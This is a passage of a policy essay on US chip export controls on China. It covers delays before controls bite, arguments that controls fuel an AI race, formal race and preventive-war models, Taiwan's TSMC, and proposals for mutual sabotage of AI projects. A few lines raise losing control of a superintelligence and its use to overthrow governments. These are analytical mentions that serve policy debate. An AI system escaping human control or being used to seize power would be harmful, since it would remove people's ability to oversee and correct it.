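In 2025 Huang also said that China was only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire called this patently false and blamed a policy of allowing exports only of chips slightly better than China's best, because it rewards American companies for exaggerating how good Chinese chips are. The remark is also hard to reconcile with Huang's hope of keeping China dependent. Chinese companies could leave Nvidia whenever they liked if Huawei were nearly as good, and if Huawei is years behind, American sales would give them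 a lot of compute they could not get otherwise.

### How soon new controls take effect

A company usually needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. Chip controls therefore start to affect new Chinese models after roughly one to two and a half years. The controls affect the use of existing models sooner, because a company can run those models on new chips as soon as the chips are installed.

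Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to work than controls on chips. The United States got the Netherlands to block sales of extreme-ultraviolet machines to China in 2019, and the damage to SMIC was clear by about 2023. Tool controls adopted in 2025 might begin to reduce chip production in the late 2020s and affect AI models around 2030. Controls on memory and chip-design software probably work faster than tool controls but more slowly than chip controls.

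Rules on rented compute take effect the fastest because they cut off access to chips that are already running. Data centres with large Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence. The table applies these delays to measures introduced at the end of 2026.

| Measure | Delay before it affects Chinese AI | First effects |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on rented compute | A few months | 2027 |
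| Chip controls | 1 to 2.5 years | Late 2027 to mid-2029 |
| Tool controls | About 5 years | Around 2031 or 2032 |

If AI takes over AI research in 2027, only the limits on rentals and the controls already in force can make much difference at the start of the window. New chip controls might take effect in time for its later stages. New controls on chipmaking tools would be too late, though the existing ones are still the main reason SMIC cannot make better chips. If AI takes over AI research between 2028 and 2030, new chip controls would have most of their effect during the window.

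Tool controls introduced now would matter most if automation comes in the 2030s, which is also when any substitution they had caused would do the most harm. Some critics see this as a dilemma for anyone who supports the controls because they expect automation soon. But new tool controls could also delay substitution. China may not have its own extreme-ultraviolet machines until well into the 2030s, and stricter limits on parts and servicing for its existing machines could reduce its output before then. That would move the real outcome away from Rhodium's 5 to 1 and towards its 17 to 1.

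## Do the controls make China race harder?

Projections of the compute gap measure China's response by how many chips it can make or obtain. Critics of the controls worry about a wider response. They argue that when Washington restricts chips to gain an advantage in AI, Beijing concludes that America wants to dominate it. In their view, Beijing then spends more on AI, concentrates its chips and researchers in fewer organizations, and stops believing American offers of restraint.

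China could cancel the effect of the controls by concentrating its chips in fewer projects, even if it made no extra chips. Suppose the largest Chinese AI company has a quarter of the country's compute. If tighter controls halved the total but also led Beijing to give half of the remainder to one national project, that project would have as much compute as the company had before. The gap in total compute between the two countries would double, but the gap between their leading projects would stay the same.

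### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this kind of spiral a security dilemma. A state that builds up its army for protection makes its neighbour less safe, because the neighbour can't be sure what the army is for. The neighbour arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. Both spend more and feel no safer, though neither wanted a fight.

Chip controls are prone to this problem because the same chips are used in targeting systems, hospitals and shopping apps. Washington may mainly want to weaken the Chinese military, but the controls apply to every Chinese company. American officials have also described broader aims. In September 2022, a few weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan said that in technologies such as advanced chips America must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

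The controls are only one source of such talk. Transformer reports that Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, has argued that either America or its adversaries will own AI. Beijing would have heard this from American executives even without the controls. But a regulation costs American companies money, so it is better evidence of what the government wants than a speech.

### The critics' arguments

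Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, gave a full version of the objection in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in mid-2025. He thinks the main danger is the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals. If the US and Chinese governments both believe this, neither can let the other get there first. Nobody will know exactly how close each side is to AGI, so a mistaken impression that the other is pulling ahead could do as much harm as a real lead. He thinks both governments might then reserve their compute for one or two companies, which would become targets.

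Triolo also blames the controls for blocking international work on AI safety, arguing that no rules can work globally without China. He wrote that the two countries were "in a critical window", but he meant the time left to agree on guardrails before the race took over. He would use that time for direct talks about AGI and, to build confidence, would ease some controls, such as those on chips for running finished models.

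He argues both that the controls have failed to stop Chinese companies from keeping pace and that they frighten Beijing into a dangerous race. Both can be true, because a government may resent an attempt to hold it back even if the attempt fails. But the first claim weakens the second, since the less the controls hinder China, the less reason Beijing has to take drastic action over them.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the supporters' own assumptions, if true, count against racing. The case for a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, assumes that the winner gains a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If so, a rival has good reason to sabotage the project or even start a preventive war. The advantage would also have to arrive very suddenly, or other states would have time to match it. Sudden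 progress leaves developers less time to make sure they can control what they have built. Whoever controls a system that can defeat any army could also use it to overthrow their own government.

They argue against a national project to build superintelligence, and they say that keeping a general technological lead over China need not involve a race to build it. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to the ordinary military case for chip controls, but it does apply to the critical-window argument, in which the controls matter because a brief lead might become decisive.

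Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to.

If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so a government would need to be only about 11 percent sure that its rival will hold back. The threshold is this low because a state gains so little by racing alone. If being the only one with superintelligence were worth 9 instead of 2, the government would have to be more than 50 percent sure. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of the controls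 mostly expect an American lead to be worth a great deal, and that is their real disagreement with Katzke and Futerman.

The controls can reduce America's need to trust China, but they can also weaken China's trust in America. In another of the paper's examples, America sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds it. If chip controls cut China's chances to 5 percent, America would be safer holding back. But China would have less reason to believe that America would do so.

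Trust also depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. They say military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. They seem right about current AI, because the models closest to automating research are also commercial products.

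Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that fierce competition makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security, and that the results get worse as AI becomes more capable. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in her chapter. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because the most dangerous time is a long, murky period before AGI in which states misjudge each other.

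Brundage objects to racing, but he does not oppose the controls. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he complained about an article that took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls don't matter. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) calls for an AI deal with China and warns that escalation by either side could undermine global security. Someone can therefore want both limits on China's chips and an agreement to stop racing, though the limits may make the agreement harder to get.

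### What China has done since 2022

China began planning its own chip industry decades before the controls. But in April 2026 testimony to Congress, published by Brookings, Kyle Chan said that American policy had twice put those plans "into high gear", first with the Trump administration's early measures on Huawei and lithography machines, and again with the controls of 2022 and 2023. China then made self-sufficiency in the whole supply chain, including the machines, a priority. Its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls.

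State funding also reflects both old plans and new urgency. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 (a 47 percent increase) and 344 billion in 2024 (a 69 percent increase). The fund was already growing before October 2022, but it grew faster afterwards. Three rounds are too few to show how much of the last increase came from the controls, and even the 2019 round followed the first American measures against Chinese technology companies.

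If American pressure were still the main reason for China's effort to replace foreign chips, a concession should have weakened that effort. The H200 decision was a fairly good test. Washington offered much better chips than before, but Beijing kept its own limits on imports, apparently to protect the market for Chinese chips. Beijing also had reason to doubt that the offer would last. Under either explanation, looser controls may no longer do much to slow the switch to Chinese chips, even if tight controls sped it up.

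Retaliation is easier to trace because it often came within days of an American measure. The table pairs each of China's main mineral controls with the measure that came just before it.

| Chinese measure | American measure just before |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to America, December 2024 | New limits on chipmaking tools and memory, one day earlier |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | New tariffs, two days earlier |
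| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Export restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, ten days earlier |

Only the December 2024 ban directly responded to chip controls. The April 2025 measure was a response to tariffs, and the October measure followed a rule about blacklisted companies in general. But the October controls did copy an American method by covering goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology.

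China later suspended the December 2024 ban and the October 2025 controls as part of a trade truce. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that China never suspended the April 2025 licences. On 9 November 2026, a week before the new American rule on rented compute, China extended the suspension of the October controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

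The November rule is the best recent test of how Beijing responds to tighter chip controls. The day after Washington issued it on 16 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*). On 18 November, Xi Jinping greeted Trump with a hug at the airport in Shenzhen.

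The following day, the two leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They did not settle the chip dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by two months (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). A separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

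These events count against the strongest version of Triolo's claim, that chip controls rule out any cooperation on AI safety. The two governments agreed on guardrails three days after one of the toughest rules so far. The agreement may be worth very little, though, and China has kept its options open by limiting its new suspensions to two months, when earlier ones lasted a year.

Beijing's restraint may also have more to do with Trump than with the rule. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says officials in Beijing blame the latest controls on divisions within the administration and therefore want to stay on good terms with the president. The security dilemma depends on what each government believes about the other's intentions, and Beijing apparently did not see this rule as a settled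 American plan for domination. It might judge the same rule differently under a president it trusted less.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services. Their main plans are the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, which came five years before the first chip controls, and the more recent AI Plus Initiative. Robots are also a priority, and the Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

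Chinese spending fits this account, since even Alibaba plans to invest far less than its American rivals. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, along with detailed technical reports. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world would probably keep both secret.

The evidence has a serious limitation, though, because China might behave differently if it had as many chips as America. Chan attributes China's priorities partly to a shortage of chips and capital, which the controls help cause. A country that lacks the chips and money to train the biggest models has good reason to focus on using smaller ones well, and a company that is behind can attract customers by giving its models away.

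Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI. In *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain* (Choyleva, 2026), the economist Diana Choyleva writes that China can pursue frontier AI and spread it through the economy at the same time. But no public evidence shows that Beijing has gathered its AI companies into a national project like the one in *AI 2027*. Its work on chips is closer to such a project. Chan compares the drive for a self-sufficient supply chain, in which Huawei coordinates the foundries and toolmakers, to the Manhattan Project.

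The controls have made China work harder to make chips, but there is little sign so far that they have made it race to superintelligence. That could change quickly. In 2025 Triolo thought that officials in Beijing knew about the idea of a decisive advantage but had not thought it through. If AI takes over AI research in America and progress visibly speeds up, they will have a much stronger reason to think it through, and they will remember that the United States restricted their chips.

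If China isn't racing, the critics' claim that the controls have already provoked a race is weaker, but supporters also have more trouble justifying American haste. They can reply that Beijing's present intentions don't matter much, because Chinese companies are only months behind and the government could take them over at any time.

### Is a close race worse than a wide lead?

Supporters of the controls answer the racing objection more directly by arguing that, even if the controls make China try harder, a wide lead is safer than a close race, because a leader with rivals just behind it can't slow down to be careful without risking its lead. Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", as Triolo notes in The Cairo Review. A supporter could share that worry and still conclude that America should widen its lead.

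*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster.

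A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with *e* at 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* at 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. Let Δ be the leader's capability lead over the second team, and *s* the leader's safety level. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will accept defeat as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/*e*, or to complete safety if that is lower, before its rival gains by cutting corners to overtake it.

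The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ/*e*:

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| Lead of 0.4 | 20% | 60% |

A wider lead makes the race safer at any given level of enmity, as supporters say, but critics are right that greater enmity makes it more dangerous if the lead stays the same. A policy that doubles both leaves the risk unchanged, at 60 percent in this example.

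Knowing more about rivals usually raises the risk. The next table gives the average risk, calculated from the paper's formulas, for two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In the model, a team has the least reason to take risks when it knows neither its own capability nor its rival's. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a team that knows both takes risks when its rival is close. When enmity between the teams is moderate, it is safer for both to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own. That gives some support to Kreps' case for openness, although she is concerned with war, which the model does not cover. Real AI companies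 can hardly be kept in complete ignorance, because they advertise their test results.

Extra competitors usually add to the danger too, which is a problem for the supporters' reply. The closest rival of a leading American AI company is usually another American company, which chip controls do not slow down. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but the derivation also works if enmity varies. The leader's safety then depends on the rival with the lowest ratio of Δ to *e*.

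Suppose a Chinese rival is 0.4 behind the leader with an enmity of 1, and an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2. Dividing each gap by the enmity gives 0.4 and 0.5, so the Chinese rival limits the leader's safety. If the controls push the Chinese rival to 0.6 behind, the leader's safety rises only to 0.5, because the American rival now sets the limit. Any further gain would require the American companies to slow down together or merge.

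### How the lead is gained

The model holds capability and enmity fixed, so it cannot show what happens when a leader gets ahead by holding its rival back. In the model, two leads of the same size are equally safe, even if one comes from better research and the other from cutting off the rival's chips. In reality, cutting off the chips is much more likely to raise enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that nations could reduce enmity by sharing technology and joining each other's projects, which is roughly the opposite of export controls.

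With that effect added, the controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity. By the earlier estimates for weak Chinese chip production, strict enforcement could lengthen the American lead from about 10 months to 16. If Δ is roughly proportional to months of lead, enmity could rise by up to 60 percent before it cancelled the benefit. If the controls also caused all of China's extra chip production, the lead would reach only 12 months, and a 20 percent rise in enmity would cancel the benefit. Nobody can measure enmity, so these figures show only how large a rise each lead could offset.

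A wide lead may carry a danger that the model omits. Katzke and Futerman argue that China would be less likely to attack an American project if it thought it could still win the race, which requires the race to be close. The lead that gives the United States time to be careful could also persuade China that it has nothing to lose by fighting.

The effect of the controls also depends on how much enmity already exists. Anthropic warns that AI may soon let governments repress people on an unprecedented scale and shift the balance of power between countries. For someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be that bad, enmity (*e*) is already close to 1 on the American side. If Beijing feels the same way about an American victory, the controls can't make relations much worse, and provoking China does little further harm. But if Beijing mostly wants AI for its factories and hospitals, the controls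 could still destroy a good deal of trust.

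## Do the controls make war over Taiwan more likely?

The most dangerous outcome the controls could provoke is a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Critics think the controls could make such a war more likely in two ways. If China can no longer buy TSMC's chips, it would lose less if a war destroyed the factories. And if AI is about to give America a large military advantage, China has a reason to attack before that happens.

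Either effect can occur without the other. The United States could cut China off from TSMC and still fail to gain a large lead in AI. It could also gain a large lead while selling China plenty of chips, if American companies had better methods.

### Thompson's case for selling chips

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived in Taipei on and off for more than two decades, argued in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* in February 2025 that China has a powerful incentive to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC's chips. He thinks American restrictions have weakened that incentive since 2018, when Washington acted against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, because Chinese firms have learned to manage with what SMIC can make. Meanwhile, in his view, the American AI industry has come to depend completely on TSMC.

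Thompson also thinks China has held back because its armed forces and manufacturing grew stronger relative to America's every year, which made it prudent to wait. If America were about to develop AI that mattered in war, and China could not get the chips to match it, waiting would no longer be prudent.

Thompson returned to the subject in January 2026, after Amodei compared selling Nvidia chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he replied that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could easily destroy, even without an invasion. If America alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he argued, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board".

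Thompson would instead let Chinese companies, including Huawei, make their chips at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best products. He would close the loopholes in the controls on chipmaking tools, so that Chinese foundries fell further behind and China needed TSMC more. He would also subsidise American factories that make the older kinds of chip used in cars and appliances, which America also gets from Taiwan. He admits that selling the chips would "unleash China in terms of AI", and that stricter tool controls might eventually lead to Chinese competitors to the Western toolmakers. He finds some of his proposals distasteful, but sees no good options.

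The table compares his policy with two others.

| American policy | China's loss if TSMC stopped working | American lead in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sell chips, block tools (Thompson) | Large | Small |
| Block most chips and tools (close to present policy) | Small, apart from smuggled and licensed chips | Large |
| Sell both | Large at first, smaller as Chinese factories improve | Small |

Thompson therefore agrees with supporters of the critical-window argument about tools but not about chips. His plan also needs Beijing's cooperation. Beijing limited imports of H200s when Washington offered them, and it might also limit how much Huawei could order from Taiwan. Chips last for years, so Chinese companies could stockpile them and then lose less in a war than Thompson expects.

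### Does dependence keep the peace?

People have long argued both that trade prevents war and that depending on foreigners makes a country insecure and therefore aggressive. The political scientist Dale Copeland tried to reconcile these views with his trade-expectations theory. In his account, a country that depends heavily on foreign goods has a strong reason for peace if its leaders expect the supply to continue. If they expect to lose it, the same dependence gives them a reason to fight while they still can.

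Thompson's plan requires Beijing to trust Washington to keep selling chips, but a future president could cut China off again after China had given up on its own factories. Renewed dependence might then be more dangerous than the present separation.

Copeland's theory also poses a problem for critics of the existing controls. China was probably in the most dangerous position in October 2022, when it depended heavily on foreign chips and tools and suddenly had little hope of getting the best ones. It responded by spending more on its own industry and did not attack anyone. As Chinese factories improve, Beijing has less to fear from a further cut-off, which in Copeland's terms removes both a motive for war and a reason for peace.

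The usual historical example is the American oil embargo on Japan. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japan's assets, and the freeze soon became an embargo. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Critics of chip controls cite the embargo as a warning because it was meant to restrain Japan but gave its leaders a reason to attack before their oil ran out.

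Historians dispute how much the embargo contributed to Japan's decision to go to war. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and already wanted the resources of Southeast Asia, so the embargo may have affected the timing of the war more than the decision to fight. Chips also differ from oil because using them doesn't consume them. Japan's navy burned oil every month it waited in 1941, which left Japan weaker, while China's existing chips keep working and it makes more each year.

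Japan could also pump the oil it captured. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) explains why China could not make similar use of TSMC's factories. They need American design software, Japanese chemicals, and machines from ASML, which itself needs German light sources and optics. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. An invader would probably end up with factories that produced nothing.

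Pham and Scholten call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. They find that trade still deters armed conflict, but its volume matters less than whether a country relies on goods it cannot replace. Russia could redirect most of its energy exports, so its trade with Europe did not stop it from invading Ukraine. Like Thompson, they think broad controls weaken the deterrent by pushing China to find substitutes. They want narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them.

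They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on when war is likely. If the danger is spread fairly evenly over the coming decades, it makes sense to preserve a system that discourages war in the long run. Someone who expects most of the danger soon might prefer a technological advantage now. The same disagreement about timing divides supporters and critics of the controls in the debate over substitution.

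Their argument is also weaker against the risk that China would destroy the factories than against the risk that it would try to capture them. If China's aim were to stop America from getting chips, a factory that nobody could run would serve it nearly as well as one it had captured. The remote shutdown would itself help cut off America's supply.

### A model of preventive war

War destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always some deal that both sides should prefer to fighting. Powell (2006) explains why they may still fail to reach it. A rising state can promise generous terms, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is stronger. If its rival expects it to break the promise, the rival may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In Powell's general result, bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together would save by staying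 at peace.

A simple version makes this precise. Suppose that America is rising and China is declining, and that they dispute a prize worth 1 each year. Every year America proposes a division, which China can accept or reject by going to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize permanently. The symbols are:

- *p*, China's chance of winning a war now.
- Δ, how much that chance will fall by next year, after which it stays the same.
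- *c*, the cost of war to China, per year.
- δ, the weight China gives to next year compared with this year. At 0.9, a gain next year counts for nine tenths as much as the same gain now.

A war now gives China *p* − *c* a year on average, which is worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − δ) over all future years. If China waits, the most America can offer this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year on, America need only offer what China could get by fighting then, which is *p* − Δ − *c* a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

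1 + δ(*p* − Δ − *c*)/(1 − δ).

China fights if war now is worth more than that. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

Δ > ((1 − δ)/δ)(1 − *p* + *c*).

With *p* at 0.5, δ at 0.9 and *c* at 0.2, the threshold is about 0.08, so China would fight if it expected its chance of winning to drop from 50 percent to below about 42 percent. With *c* at 5, as in a nuclear war, the threshold is about 0.61. China's chance of winning cannot fall by 0.61 when it starts at 0.5, so no shift in power would be large enough to cause a war.

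The formula makes war look somewhat too likely when the costs are high, because it lets America push China's share below zero. If the most China can lose by giving in is the whole prize, then with these values of *p* and δ it never fights once *c* reaches 0.4, because taking everything for a year and nothing afterwards would be better than war. But leaders who thought that giving in would end their rule, or their country, might accept much higher costs.

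In another respect, the formula makes peace look too easy, because it assumes that America would give up the entire prize for a year to avoid a war, which no president is likely to do.

The threshold for war also depends on which state makes the offers. In Powell's own version the declining state makes them, so it keeps what both sides save by not fighting and has more reason to wait. If it cares about the future nearly as much as the present, it fights only when Δ is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the threshold is 0.25, about three times as high as 0.08. These numbers are useful for comparing influences on the risk of war, but not much use for estimating how large the risk is.

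#### Takeoff speed and TSMC in the model

A faster takeoff increases Δ, the yearly drop in China's chance of winning. Suppose that American AI will eventually reduce that chance from 0.5 to 0.2. If this happens within a year, Δ is 0.3, nearly four times the threshold of 0.08. If it happens evenly over ten years, Δ is 0.03, which is below the threshold, and the two countries keep bargaining.

A slow takeoff may still be dangerous. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) extends this kind of model to shifts in power that take many periods, and finds that a fairly slow but persistent decline can also cause war, sometimes after a delay.

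China's dependence on TSMC raises *c*, the yearly cost of war. If losing TSMC would raise *c* from 0.2 to 0.3, the threshold rises only from 0.078 to 0.089, whereas shortening the takeoff from ten years to one multiplies Δ by ten. Dependence on TSMC could still prevent a war if it happened to push *c* past 0.4. But China would also lose many lives and much of its foreign trade in a war, so the loss of TSMC's chips is only part of *c*. In this model, critics have more reason to worry about a sudden American advantage than about China's lost stake in TSMC.

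The controls create only part of that advantage. Even under the looser of Rhodium Group's two policies, the United States would have seven times as much compute as China in 2027. If AI is about to transform military power, Beijing faces most of the shift whether or not Washington tightens the rules. The controls cause a war only if they push Δ from just below the threshold to above it.

The controls could also make war less likely by weakening China's armed forces now. If *p* were 0.3 instead of 0.5 and *c* stayed at 0.2, China would gain nothing by fighting, however fast its position was worsening. This effect is probably small so far, because military uses need relatively few chips.

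### Would Beijing see the shift coming?

The model assumes that both sides know the size of Δ. Real leaders would have to guess it from what they can learn about American companies, and uncertainty can itself cause wars. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises research with Alexandre Debs on countries that gain power by investing in weapons. In their account, war requires some doubt about what the investor is doing. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the investor holds back because it knows that going ahead would provoke an attack.

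AI fits this theory only partly. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what the models inside it can do, and companies may keep their best models for internal research. The investors are also mostly private firms looking for profits. To avoid a war, a government could cancel a weapons programme much more easily than it could make an entire industry hold back.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), predicts that Beijing will follow American AI progress closely, and says American projects probably lack the security to prevent this. It also notes that more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that language models will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). China's leaders could therefore fail to see American research as a threat even if their spies reported on it accurately.

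*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly doubts that either country would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Either government might take the same risk to deny its rival a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

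#### RAND's estimate of the risk

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worked through three scenarios for RAND and concluded that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the final report:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
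- how well an attack would work
- what an attack would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The simple model includes the shift and the cost. It leaves out whether an attack would work, which matters a great deal in Taiwan's case.

Burdette and Demelash find that the danger of war is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The critical-window argument rests on nearly the same beliefs, so Chinese leaders would have the strongest reason to attack if they came to agree with Aschenbrenner about AI.

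Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees this as a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. Politicians ought to know how powerful AI could become, but telling them may make war more likely. Seven months later, Anthropic published its case for a large American lead, which officials in Beijing can also read.

The less expected finding is that a country is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. On present trends, the United States would hold that monopoly. The simple model shows why it might be tempted to fight, since a state with a 90 percent chance of winning and a war cost of 0.2 would do so over an expected fall of just 0.03.

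Chinese nuclear weapons would make an attack on China much more dangerous. But if the controls led China to replace foreign chips with its own sooner, Washington could be tempted to attack in the 2030s as its lead in compute shrank. The likely targets would be Chinese data centres or chip factories, and the war might have little to do with Taiwan at first.

### Nuclear deterrence and sabotage

The value of *c* depends heavily on whether China keeps its ability to destroy American cities. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it will. To escape Chinese retaliation, America would need AI that would let it either destroy every Chinese nuclear weapon at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

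Fearon concludes that even a country with superintelligence could not safely invade a nuclear power. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. China could make such a strike harder with decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a country can deliver a bomb by underwater drone or smuggle one in with ordinary contraband.

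If Chinese leaders agree with him, they have little reason to start a war to survive. An American lead would also be worth less than many of its supporters think. Karl Mueller of RAND warns in the same collection that leaders' false belief in a coming first strike could lead them to attack as easily as a true one.

Taiwan is a harder case than an invasion of mainland China. Fearon lists it among the disputes in which nuclear powers might care enough to run serious risks. He compares such crises to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of a nuclear exchange. The side that cares more can therefore beat the side with better weapons, and Beijing may well care more about Taiwan than Washington does.

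He also guesses that AGI would favour defenders in ordinary warfare, because attackers have to cross open ground or water under accurate fire. That would help Taiwan in the long run, but it could persuade Beijing that its best chance of taking the island is now. China's nuclear weapons protect its own territory, but they would not preserve its chance of a successful invasion.

#### Mutual sabotage

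Beijing might have easier ways to slow American AI than a war over Taiwan. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers already deter one another from seizing control through AI, because each can sabotage the others' projects. A rival could start with cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as bombing data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They consider preventive attacks much more likely than Burdette and Demelash do.

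*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's project on the geopolitics of AGI, replies that the threat is not credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be certain enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

These objections are much weaker when the target is TSMC. Its most advanced factories are few, within easy range of Chinese missiles, and not on American soil. If Beijing cannot do much damage to American data centres, Taiwan becomes a more tempting target by comparison.

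RAND's researchers mostly want to make attacks less rewarding. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development across many protected data centres with spare capacity, so that no single site is essential. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes strengthening the whole AI industry against disruption and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. A government could take these measures with or without chip controls. But as long as so many of the chips come from Taiwan, protecting data centres in America leaves the chip supply exposed.

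### What would destroying TSMC achieve?

If TSMC's factories in Taiwan stopped working tomorrow, American AI chips already in data centres would keep working. America would lose its future supply, and the damage to AI research would depend on how soon that research became automated.

The growth law can give a rough idea. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of America's lead, including that the leader takes 12 months to reach some important level. It also assumes that an attack stops all new chip supplies and that nobody replaces them.

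| When the supply of new chips stops | Automated research needed to reach the level |
|---|---|
| Never | 12 months |
| When automated research begins | 16 months |
| One year earlier | 30 months |
| Two years earlier | 54 months |

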